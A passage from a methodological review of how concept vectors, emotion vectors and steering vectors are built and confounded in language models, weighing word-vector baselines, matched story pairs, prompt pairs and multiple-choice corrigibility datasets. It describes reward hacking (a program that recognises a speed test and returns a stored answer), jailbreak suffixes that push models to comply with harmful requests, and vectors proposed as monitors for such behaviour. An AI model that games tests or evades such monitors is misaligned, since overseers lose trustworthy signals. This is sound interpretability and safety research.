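For emotion, Barenholtz used the stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for Ogunlana's replication, one for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. Ogunlana discarded more than a third of the texts, mostly because they named an emotion, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Some emotions kept 91 stories and others only 41, so the topics no longer cancel exactly when the averages are subtracted. To guard against the worst consequence of this, Barenholtz tested only on held-out topics, which left 188 test stories.

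Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification among all twelve emotions was correct for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing and 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion in the test stories.

Barenholtz then built directions without stories, by taking the static vector for each emotion's name and subtracting the mean of the other eleven names' vectors. These directions still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the stories and chose the right emotion 28 to 33% of the time. The prompt keeps a word like "desperate" out of a story, but the vector for "desperate" reflects the words that appear near it in ordinary text, and the story contains many of those words. The original study's example for "desperate" is a man who faces arrest and has lost his job, and whose wife has left him. Directions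 built from stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUROC than those built from names, so the stories contribute vocabulary that the name alone does not supply.

As with Hollowell's input embeddings, the stories' vocabulary still revealed the emotion despite the ban on emotion words. The results don't show how much a language model would add, because Barenholtz did not run one on the same stories. Qwen, which wrote the stories, is also a much weaker model than Claude. It broke the rule so often that its surviving stories may use words closer in meaning to the forbidden ones than Claude's do, which would let averaged word vectors recover more of the emotion. Averaging the word vectors of the stories that Hollowell had Claude write would be an easy way to check this.

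Averaged word vectors also recover emotions from text written by people. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on GoEmotions, a public collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, using about 43,000 comments to build the directions and 5,400 to test them. The mean AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed every comment that contained one of the labels, a synonym or a related form (244 words in all), which took out about a quarter of the comments. The AUROC fell by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81. Thousands of Reddit users wrote these comments with no instructions about vocabulary, whereas a single model wrote the stories under a strict prompt, yet in both cases most of the information about emotion is in words that do not name it. The two scores can't be used to rank the sources because the number of emotions, the length of the texts and the labelling all differ.

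Nobody appears to have published this baseline for Keeman's clinical vignettes, which are not among Barenholtz's four cases. Keeman guarantees only that the vignettes don't name emotions, and results from both the stories and the Reddit comments suggest that removing names makes little difference. On the pain sentences, keywords scored 0.73 and word averages scored 0.85 to 0.88. VADER's scores on the vignettes correspond to an AUROC of 0.69, so a word average might well score in the 0.80s there too. A score near 0.5 would strongly favour the vignettes, because it would mean that matching characters, settings and objects had removed emotional cues from the vocabulary. The test requires no access to a language model, and Barenholtz has released a script that runs it on any labelled set of texts. Twin vignettes should stay together in either the training set or the test set, and the test set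 should consist of whole domains.

### Where language models go further

Prompted by Barenholtz's work, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own version of the test. Averaged word vectors again separated pain from the controls, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences, but they did not reproduce several other properties of the pain direction.

The two versions of the sentences gave similar directions in the language models, with an average cosine of 0.61, compared with only 0.14 to 0.30 in word vectors. This matters for choosing texts because a direction that stays similar when a template replaces free wording depends less on the wording. However, a cosine of 0.61 is still an angle of about 52 degrees. It also depends on the comparison texts, rising to 0.92 when both versions use neutral sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues compare the language models with word vectors only under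 the original recipe.

Language models and word vectors also differed on sentences about someone else's pain. Changing the pain sentences from "I" to "he", "she" or "they" lowered their average score in the language models from 0.84 to −0.07. In word vectors, the score rose in two cases, barely moved in a third and fell from 0.68 to 0.29 in the fourth. Replacing "I" with "she" can change a word average, but the average cannot connect the pronoun to the injury.

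In the most instructive test, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 of their short conversations in which a user insults the model, denies that it is a person or harshly criticises its work. In the new versions, users directed the same words at themselves, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The average score on the pain direction fell from 0.58 to 0.12 for insults, from 0.70 to 0.19 for denials of personhood and from 0.25 to −0.15 for criticism. The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category. The rewrites changed slightly more than the target in 19 of the 60 pairs, but the drop was nearly as large when those pairs were excluded.

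It is less clear what the direction responds to in these conversations. The researchers read the activation just before the model replies, so the direction could reflect harm to the model, harm to whoever speaks next, or simply being addressed with hostility. They say their tests do not settle this. But the pain direction does distinguish between the two versions, which a probe that only averaged word associations should hardly be able to do.

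The baseline also can't reproduce steering, since a table of word vectors generates no text. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain vector from the natural sentences to the activations while the models continued neutral prompts about things like putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, all 25 models moved from vague discomfort to first-person statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. The vector from the template sentences had a similar effect in 23 models. That vector promotes words such as "burning" and "excruciating" when converted directly into vocabulary, yet the steered models mostly wrote about being unworthy or overwhelmed and hardly mentioned the body. If steering only made the vector's associated words more likely, we would expect the models to write more about burning. However, a vector with these effects can still contain confounds,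 because steering adds everything in the vector, including anything the pain sentences happen to share.

### Scenarios in which only a quantity changes

Researchers can also keep the wording nearly the same and vary how much reason there is for an emotion. According to Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude's emotion vectors on graded scenarios like this, in which a single quantity changes between versions. He did not try to reproduce these tests, because averaged word vectors would barely differ from one version to the next. He thinks graded scenarios and steering are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

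"Almost nothing" can be made exact. Take the sentence "The child has been missing for two hours" and change "two" to "nine". The score of a word average changes by

(v·e(nine) − v·e(two))/8,

because the sentence has eight words and the other seven stay the same. This need not be zero, and a fear direction might happen to give larger numbers higher scores. So a single graded series does not completely exclude an explanation in terms of words. But now take "The child has enough air for two hours", which also has eight words. Changing "two" to "nine" alters the word average by exactly the same amount as before, whatever the direction v. A reader's fear for the child grows in the first sentence and shrinks in the second. No average of fixed word vectors can move in opposite directions for the two, so a vector that does so must draw on how the number relates to the rest of the sentence. Any graded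 test would be stronger for including a pair like this.

Such scenarios are an especially good test of vectors built from a model's stories, because those vectors may reflect the writer's habits, such as the racing hearts in Claude's stories about fear or a breathless rhythm. A plain sentence about a missing child has no racing heart, and its rhythm is the same whether the child has been missing for two hours or nine. Topic, length, style and author contribute equally to every version, so they drop out of the comparison. If activation along the fear vector still rises with the hours, the vector has captured something about fear that also applies to a different writer's text in a different genre. A useful series of scenarios may need only a dozen sentences, while building the vectors may take thousands of texts.

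A vector can pass the graded-series test without isolating fear. In the earlier toy example, a difference of means that had absorbed some lyrical style was u + 0.6w. Projections onto this vector would rise with the concept u in a graded series, as they would for a clean vector, because the style w stays constant. The fault shows up only in lyrical texts without the concept, so Keeman's vivid but uneventful scenes are suited to detecting it. A graded series about a missing child also doesn't distinguish the child's danger from anyone's fear, since the two increase together. Separating them would require a scenario that fixes the number of hours the child has been missing and varies whether the parent knows.

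## Matched story pairs for 1,036 concepts

Changing only one fact in a scenario keeps almost everything else in the text the same, but someone has to devise each scenario by hand. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) instead had two large language models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write matched stories. The stories covered 1,036 contrasts related to AI safety, such as honesty versus deception, with 1,000 stories for each side of a contrast. The study then ran them through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so each model processed only text that other models had written.

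### From one sentence to 2,000 stories

Each contrast starts from a description of one or two sentences. One contrast is between genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, which means earning credit from a scoring system without doing the task. In its description, one agent works earnestly towards the objective while another exploits the reward system, and the question is whether an agent solves the problem or "just appears to". Scherbakov and colleagues call the description the only human input, though they drafted these descriptions with help from language models.

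For each combination of contrast, language and genre, a writer model invents ten set-ups and writes two stories from each, one for each side of the contrast. A set-up might be a programmer who has to get a slow program through a speed test by Friday. In one story she rewrites the slow part, and in the other she makes the program recognise the test and return a stored answer.

Each side of a contrast has 1,000 stories, one for each combination of 5 languages, 10 genres, 10 set-ups and 2 writers. The languages are English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, and the genres include diaries, letters, news reports and fables. The whole set has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500, or $0.48 per contrast.

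One request produces all ten set-ups and their 20 stories, so the writing model can see the first story of each pair while writing the second. This makes it easier to keep the characters and events the same, but the model may also exaggerate the contrast. The paper does not state whether the order of the two sides varies. If the same side always comes first, the vector will also include any differences that tend to arise between a first and a second telling.

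The vector is the difference of means between the two sides, again leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story.

### How the opposite shapes the vector

Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair as the unit, because one concept set against different opposites gives different vectors. Suppose a story's activation contains a component g if the agent achieves the goal, a if the agent appears to achieve it, and d if the agent deceives someone. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular. Reward hacking is then a + d, genuine success is g + a, and an honest failure is 0. The vector for reward hacking depends on the comparison:

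- against genuine success: (a + d) − (g + a) = d − g
- against honest failure: (a + d) − 0 = a + d

These two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, although both use the same reward-hacking stories. Along d − g, hacking scores 1, honest failure scores 0 and genuine success scores −1, so a monitor that used this vector with a low threshold would flag people who tried and failed.

A text that expresses a concept can also be compared with one that lacks it. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "This film is wonderful", which can be compared with "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". Praise and condemnation both express a strong opinion, so subtracting one from the other cancels that component, but subtracting the neutral remark leaves it in. Keeman's neutral twins also provide a comparison in which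 the concept is absent.

The choice of contrast also affects steering. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used conceptors, filters that keep several directions at different strengths. Filters fitted to opposing texts amplified both sides of a concept more consistently than those fitted to its presence and absence.

Scherbakov and colleagues chose named opposites partly to avoid a weakness they see in the 171-emotion method. They argue that its vector for "calm" mainly represents pleasantness, rather than the contrast between calm and anxiety, because most of the emotions on its list are unpleasant. But most of their own contrasts also have a good side and a bad side. The largest component their vectors share, which they label valence, accounts for 23 to 25% of the vectors' total squared length. The vector for reward hacking therefore probably includes some general disapproval.

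Related contrasts also have similar vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm, compared with a median of 0.163 with all the other contrasts. The researchers show that even the closest neighbours differ by more than sampling error, but a story about empathy would still score almost as high on the warmth vector as a story about warmth.

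### What the shared set-up leaves unbalanced

*AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasts automatically, notes that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, wording and format as well as in the concept. In the story pairs, a shared set-up fixes the premise and characters, and the prompt specifies 200 to 400 words for both sides. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated the length ratio for every contrast, but they used it only to predict how quickly the vectors stabilise and do not report the ratios, so it is unclear whether the two sides came out equal in length. They also report no measure of sentence length, punctuation or other features of style. The stories are public, so anyone could run these checks.

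They measured wording, and it is far from balanced between the two sides. They represented each English story by its words and two-word phrases, giving rarer ones more weight, and computed a difference of means from these weighted counts. On held-out stories, this difference separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986, and the AUROC exceeded 0.90 for 92% of the contrasts. "Sorry" occurs in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Removing 107 common words such as "the" barely changed the median. The AUROC was lower for some contrasts, including egoism against altruism (0.719) and truthfulness against lying (0.834). By Barenholtz's standard, a language model's near-perfect score on these stories is therefore weak evidence.

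Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much the vectors depend on particular words. In ten contrasts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

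The researchers conclude that the vectors capture the concept rather than just its characteristic words. The test shows that most of these vectors do not depend on a few dozen words, but the researchers don't report how well the remaining words separate the two sides. If "sorry" disappears but "confessed", "blame" and "forgive" stay, the remaining words may separate the stories almost as well as before.

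### How many stories a vector needs

The dataset was large enough for Scherbakov and colleagues to measure the effect of using fewer stories. They built pairs of vectors from separate samples, compared the vectors' directions, and tested how well the vectors classify held-out stories. The table gives the range of medians across the three models.

| Stories per side | How they drew the two sides | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two vectors |
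|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Independently | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | Independently | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | As matched pairs | not given | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | As matched pairs | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector computed from eight stories per side already classifies well, but a second vector computed from eight other stories is about 65 degrees away from it. As in the toy example with style, a tilted direction can still rank the texts correctly.

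The figures fit a simple model. Suppose each vector is the true difference v plus a random error whose squared length is k/n times that of v, where n is the number of stories per side. Two vectors with independent errors then have a cosine of about

1/(1 + k/n).

Theory predicts the 1/n decline. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept vector, including one computed as a difference of means, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random comparison examples. The cosines at 8 stories imply a k between 9 and 12.5. With these values, the formula gives cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, the same range that Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

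At 500 stories, the same values of k predict an agreement of only 0.98, which is lower than the measured value. This is probably because the larger samples kept each story with its partner, so the effects of their shared set-up cancelled. The cosines for matched pairs imply a k of 2.5 to 3. By this estimate, one matched pair reduces random error as much as about four unmatched stories on each side. Some of the gain must come from the variety of the dataset, since independent draws can put more Mandarin stories or more fables on one side. Matching would help less in a set with one language and one genre.

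A researcher can rarely write 128 texts per side. Keeman's larger set has 24 vignettes per emotion, each with a neutral twin. If his texts varied as much as these stories do, the vectors from two sets of that size would have a cosine of about 0.9, compared with 0.7 without the twins. Vectors for a single domain, from four pairs, would have a cosine of only about 0.6. These estimates are rough because one person's vignettes in one language probably vary less than the stories, but they are also much shorter, which makes each average noisier.

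Small sets are therefore enough to detect a concept, but comparing directions built from them is risky. If a study builds vectors from a handful of texts and finds a low cosine between grief in two models' stories, or between grief and sadness, the cause may be sampling error. This probably affects Jeong's comparison of reading and writing, which used three passages and ten stories per emotion, and the results of van der Ben and colleagues, who used nine stories per emotion. The error in their vectors may differ from the figures here, because both studies subtracted an average over many emotions instead of a single opposite.

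The number of texts needed also depends on the concept. Contrasts whose two sides use similar words converged more slowly (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65), and truthfulness against lying was among the slowest 5% in every model. Matching the wording closely removes confounds, but it also leaves a smaller difference to measure and so requires more pairs. A pilot can show whether a concept is difficult, since accuracy with eight stories per side predicted how well a contrast's vectors would eventually agree (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.82).

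More texts reduce only the random error. Noël's vectors for test recognition barely changed between halves of the same data but differed widely between phrasings. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept from different datasets had low cosine similarity. An agreement of 0.995 means that another 1,000 stories from the same writers and prompts would give nearly the same vector, which would still reflect any habits those writers have.

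### New languages, genres and writers

Scherbakov and colleagues next left out all the stories in one language, in one genre or by one writer, and built a vector from the rest. They used this vector to classify the left-out stories, then compared it with a vector built from only those stories. The table again gives the range of medians across the three models.

| Left out | AUROC on the stories left out | Cosine between the two vectors |
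|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One writer | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Classification hardly suffers when the vector comes from the other groups, even with equal numbers of stories, where the median difference in AUROC was at most 0.002. The language test is the most demanding check on whether wording explains the results, because a vector that only detected the English word "sorry" would fail on Russian stories. But a multilingual model may represent translations of a word similarly, so a vector that responds to apologies in general could still pass.

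The directions change most when the writer changes. Two random halves of the full set agree at a cosine of 0.994 or better, so sampling error explains little of the drop to 0.87 between writers. If each writer's vector is the sum of a common part and a part specific to that writer, with all these parts perpendicular and the two specific parts equal in length, then a cosine of 0.87 means that each specific part is 0.39 times as long as the common part and each vector is about 21 degrees away from it. This comparison directly measures how much a model's way of writing affects a concept vector, while Van der Ben and colleagues' correlations with human ratings could show such an effect only indirectly.

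Adding writers should reduce the part specific to each writer. If these parts are independent, averaging over two writers raises the cosine with the common part from 0.93 to 0.96, and averaging over twelve raises it to 0.99. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses the Rosetta Concept Pairs, which cover 17 concepts. Fourteen models from five companies wrote pairs of sentences on the same topic, one with the concept and one without, and about 12 of the models contributed to each topic. A pair stayed in the set only if all the contributing models agreed on its label. This filter removes ambiguous pairs, but it does not control for other differences between the two sentences, and it may favour the most obvious examples.

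Neither dataset shows what all the models have in common. In the Scherbakov dataset, both writers also worked from the same prompt with the same two sample outputs. Any habit the models share, such as conveying guilt through an averted gaze, stays in the common part of this calculation no matter how many models are added. To measure such habits, a person would have to write stories from the same set-ups and compare the resulting vectors. No such comparison exists for these 1,036 contrasts.

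### Five ways to present the same story

Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story to the reading model in five formats: on its own, after a description naming both sides of the contrast, as a user's message, as the assistant's reply to a general request for a story, and as the assistant's reply to a request naming both sides. In every format, they averaged activations over the story's tokens. Across the three models, the average cosine between formats ranged from 0.897 (an angle of 26 degrees) to 0.983, which they describe as almost identical.

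The format matters so little because it is the same for both sides, so its effect largely cancels. In Noël's experiment, the wording of the prompt was the difference between the two sides, so its effect could not cancel. An instruction that asks only for a story about reward hacking would also occur on one side only, so the formats that name both sides do not show what effect it would have.

Contrasts about moral or emotional conduct, such as comforting versus tormenting, changed least between formats, so the format is a minor concern for emotion vectors. Contrasts about how an answer is presented, such as verbosity versus terseness or stating assumptions versus leaving them implicit, changed most.

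### Finding the concepts in real text

To test the vectors outside the stories, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 conversations between people and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each contrast, they ranked the texts mainly by their highest-scoring tokens and kept the top 128. They marked the five strongest tokens in each text, along with their neighbours, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, passed the text if at least one marked span clearly expressed the intended side.

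In every model, all 1,036 contrasts had at least one accepted example in one of the two collections, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64 in a single collection. This is good evidence that the vectors respond to their concepts outside the stories, but it does not measure how often they respond to something else.

Even among the top 0.1% of texts, between 46% and 51% failed the check. Some failures are unavoidable, because a rare concept may not occur in 128 of the texts. But the check is also lenient, because the judge is given the side the detector chose and a text needs only one good span to pass. If texts have five spans marked for the intended side, and each span has an independent 13% chance of passing, about half of the texts will pass.

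The search also has no baseline, because the judge did not rate randomly chosen passages or passages selected by random directions, which Hollowell used as a control for his emotion vectors. A concept such as formality may be present in a large share of web pages, in which case any ranking would produce many accepted examples. The search also does not measure how many examples the vector missed. If 1% of the 128,000 texts expressed a concept and 64 of the top 128 passed, the search would have found 5% of the examples.

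Estimating the error rates would require the judge to rate texts from the whole range of scores without knowing what the detector had chosen. Anyone who wants to use a reward-hacking vector as a monitor needs those rates, because a detector that is right about half of its highest-scoring texts may be wrong about nearly all of its lower-scoring ones.

### Steering and graded doses

For the steering test, gpt-oss-120b drafted 24 neutral prompts for each of 1,035 contrasts, and the three instruction-tuned models answered them with the vector added in either direction. (The drafting model produced no usable prompts for the remaining contrast.) The same judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for staying on the topic and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

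H = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and is 0 if any rating is 0. At the best layer and strength, the average was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. An average near 1.2 could mean that most answers were moderately good, or that 60% were perfect and 40% failed completely.

Strong steering often made the text repetitive. At the highest strength, 47.0% of Qwen's answers steered towards the second-named side of a contrast were highly repetitive, compared with 19.1% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma. In a smaller test of 20 contrasts on Qwen, steering raised the share of words typical of the target side from 1.87% to 3.99% of the output. Part of the steering effect is therefore a change of vocabulary, although a larger rise in such words was only weakly correlated with better steering scores (rank correlation 0.36).

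The main steering test compares steered answers only with unsteered ones, but a test on jailbreaks also includes random directions. Scherbakov and colleagues appended optimised strings of nonsense to harmful requests, which made the models more likely to comply, and then steered towards the safe side of the five vectors that the strings had shifted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random directions. For Llama it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions, and for Gemma it barely changed. In at least two models, then, steering with some of the vectors reduces harmfulness much more than random disturbance does.

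The researchers also ran a graded test like the one Sofroniew and colleagues ran on Claude. In their prompts, a user reports taking 1,000 to 9,000 mg of Tylenol, or rising amounts of cough syrup or ibuprofen. Another user reports walking 1,000 to 9,000 steps, to control for the effect of rising numbers alone. Activations of the vectors they plot rise with the dose of each drug and stay nearly flat for steps.

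However, they selected these vectors, two per model out of 1,036, because the vectors rose most for drugs relative to steps, and then compared them with a single random direction. A fair control would pick the best two of 1,036 random directions, some of which would also rise. Naming one vector in advance, such as fear against calm, and reporting its response whatever the result would be more convincing still.

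## Contrasting prompts written by researchers

In many steering studies, researchers write pairs of short prompts instead of using stories. Each pair has one prompt for each side of a concept, and averaging the differences in activation within the pairs gives a steering vector. A template makes it quick to write fifty pairs, but anything else that the template changes along with the concept also enters the vector.

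*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) built vectors this way for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. It used 50 pairs per trait and read activations at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The paper prints only one pair per trait, so the other 49 may differ in other ways.

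The formality pair contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The first prompt asks for an email, presumably to someone at work, and the second asks for a text message to a friend. A vector built from such pairs may respond to emails or workplaces as much as to formality.

Other pairs have similar faults. In the politeness pair, the polite reply goes to a colleague and the blunt one to "someone". The agreeableness pair contrasts warm support for a colleague's proposal with sharp resistance to it, although a person can reject a proposal warmly. The sentiment pair is the best matched because both prompts ask for a product review.

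The truthfulness pair has a different problem, because neither prompt contains a true or false statement. One asks for an accurate summary of "this event", the other asks the model to make up plausible details about it, and neither identifies the event. The vector therefore contrasts a request to report with a request to invent, and a novelist's request for made-up details might score much like a liar's. The statements that Bürger and colleagues used, such as "The city of Paris is in France", contrast true with false text directly. In such a set, each country should appear equally often in true and false statements, so that the vector doesn't reflect which country is mentioned.

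### Rewriting the formality pair

Suppose the activations for the two formality prompts differ by f + g + r, where f, g and r are perpendicular unit vectors for formality, genre and recipient. If every pair in the set also differs in genre and recipient in the same way, the average difference is still f + g + r, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with f. Adding more pairs from the same template will not change this.

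A better pair would use two emails to the same colleague:

- Please forward the sales figures to me prior to Friday.
- Please shoot the sales figures over to me before Friday.

The two emails now have the same genre, recipient, request, deadline and number of words, and both contain "please", which keeps politeness roughly equal. Their wording still has to differ because formality is largely a matter of wording. Vignettes about rage are harder to match because the event that conveys the emotion has to change too. Other pairs need different formal words, or the vector may detect "prior to" instead of formality.

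These emails are themselves formal or informal, whereas the original prompts only request formal or informal text. To get a vector for the request, a researcher could vary genre and formality independently by asking for a formal email, a formal text message, an informal email and an informal text message. If the recipient stays the same, the formal requests average f + g/2 and the informal ones average g/2, so their difference is f. The two sets of prompts would still differ in the words "formal" and "informal", and paraphrasing would only partly fix this.

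### What steering can identify

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main argument is about a different ambiguity. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the activations at strength α. For small changes, the model's scores for the next token are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the vector of scores without steering and J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the scores respond to the activation. If there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. The set of all such directions is the null space of J. From the output, a researcher can learn Jv but not which of these vectors produced it.

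For example, suppose activations have three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then steer identically, though their cosine similarity is 0.41. Testing more prompts does not distinguish the vectors if the third coordinate never affects the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that successful steering cannot by itself show that a vector represents a concept.

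The argument does not apply in the same way to detection. The two vectors in the example give the activation (0, 0, 1) scores of 0 and 5, so they are different probes. The argument also does not explain the fault in the formality pair. Whether the model writes an email or a text message affects its output, so the genre component is not in the null space. Steering might reveal this fault if the steered model began to write emails without being asked.

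The mathematics is sound for small changes, but the experiments provide weaker support for a large null space than the paper suggests. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space of J from the directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, rather than measuring it directly, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the two to be the same. With one activation per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions. The method would therefore assign at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions to the null space, regardless of how the model used them.

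A more direct test is to add a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length. If this vector lay in the null space, adding it would not change the next-token scores. In Qwen, it changed the scores 85 to 105% as much as v had, and in Llama 54 to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the change was smaller than when they replaced v with a random vector. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are perpendicular and equal in size, adding the new one while keeping v causes 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as much change as replacing v. The measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

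The added vectors had little effect on the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath used classifiers to score each trait in the output and measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Averaged over ten random additions, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for each trait and model, and they treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. We would expect this even without a null space, because there is no particular reason for a random direction to make text more formal.

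They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The two directions had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores of text steered with them differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is more interesting because both vectors come from standard methods. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had changed the trait much, and the tables include no effect size for steered against unsteered text that would let readers check this.

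### Pairs that differ in one letter

Multiple-choice questions allow a much closer match between the two members of a pair. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) follows a method that Rimsky and colleagues introduced. Each prompt contains a question and two answers, labelled (A) and (B). The researchers append A to one copy of the prompt and B to another, so the text before the letter is identical. They then take the difference between the activations at the two letters.

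In one such question, an AI assistant is told that it will give less help to users who don't pay, and is asked whether it (A) consents or (B) refuses. The pair is meant to capture corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The activation at the letter can reflect corrigibility because the model can relate the letter to the answer it labels.

Most of these questions come from the Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model generated 1,000 examples per category. Researchers devised the format, but any recurring patterns in the questions and answers come from the model.

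The letters themselves are the most obvious confound. If the corrigible answer is always (A), the vector also contains the difference between the letters A and B. Let the difference for pair i be

dᵢ = c + sᵢ·t,

where c is the concept, t is the difference between the letters, and sᵢ is +1 if the positive answer is (A) and −1 if it is (B). The average is c + s̄·t, where s̄ is the average of the signs. If each letter marks the positive answer in half the pairs, s̄ is 0 and the letters cancel. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in this way, and they did the same for "Yes" and "No" where these were the answers.

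Splitting the letters exactly in half is safer than assigning them by coin flips. With 290 pairs, coin flips typically leave s̄ about 0.06 away from 0. If t is ten times as long as c, the letters then contribute a component about 0.6 times as long as the concept's.

Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering depended on which letter marked the positive answer, even when the letters were balanced in the data used to make the vector. They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat and measured how much the vector raised the score of the positive answer's letter relative to the other letter. The corrigibility vector worked better when the positive answer was (B), while a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was (A). On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Balancing removes the average difference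 between the letters from the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently in different prompts.

### When every question has the same subject

A vector built from pairs of prompts with identical questions can also be specific to the subject of those questions. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, built a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B from 290 such pairs. They note as a possible limitation that the vector may include features related to computer science and language modelling, because all the questions concern changes to a language model, but they did not measure this.

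Subtraction should remove much of the subject matter, because both members of a pair contain the same question. Subject matter can still enter the vector if the model represents consent to a software change differently from consent in general. Every pair would then contribute the same extra component, like z in the earlier toy example with lyrical texts, and averaging would not reduce it. One way to check is to write questions in which a cook accepts or rejects a correction to a recipe, and test whether the vector separates acceptances from rejections.

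Mayne and colleagues hoped that interpreting a vector might help detect such confounds. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the corrigibility vector down into features, but the output mostly reflected a fixed bias that the autoencoder adds. The bias dominated because it is suited to ordinary activations, which have much larger norms than the steering vector. Four of the corrigibility vector's five strongest features were also among the five strongest for a vector of zeros, and the top feature scored 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector.

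Sparse autoencoders also cannot represent a feature that the vector reduces. Of the features active on either side of the pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing each side's activations before subtracting, which would avoid both problems. That might reveal whether features for computing remain.

### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

If the pairs isolate a behaviour, different ways of prompting for it should give similar vectors. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. He varied whether the prompt ended with an answer, began with an instruction, and included five worked examples. This gives seven types of prompt rather than eight, because the two sides of a pair would be identical without any of the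 three.

Vectors for the same dataset had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 across these types. The most similar vectors (0.61 to 0.86) came from prompts that ended with an answer and also had instructions, examples or both. Braun suggests that prompts with and without an appended answer gave dissimilar vectors because he read the activations at different points. He read them at the answer if there was one, when the model is about to predict what follows it, and otherwise at the end of the question, when the model is about to choose an answer. But the three types without an appended answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other, so position explains only part of the dissimilarity.

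Scherbakov and colleagues got much closer agreement between story formats because they averaged only over the stories' own tokens and put the same text around the stories on both sides of the contrast. Braun's instructions and examples encouraged the behaviour on one side and discouraged it on the other, so they were part of the difference he measured and could not cancel out.

The calculation used to compare vectors from two story writers also applies here. At a cosine of 0.86, the part specific to each prompt type is 0.4 times as long as the common part. At a cosine of 0.07, the specific part is 3.6 times as long, so most of the vector depends on the type of prompt.

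No prompt type steered best across the datasets. All seven moved the answers in the intended direction on average, but each moved them in the wrong direction on 29 to 43% of the test questions. The types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 between many of them. They agreed much less on individual questions, where success with the five-example prompts correlated negatively with success under many other types. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore change different answers.

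Instructions made the vectors more stable but not more effective. In most datasets, ten pairs with an instruction and no appended answer were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all 500 pairs, compared with about 150 pairs when there was only an appended answer. This is probably because the same instruction recurs in every pair. Similarly, Noël could recover a phrasing's own vector from a single task.

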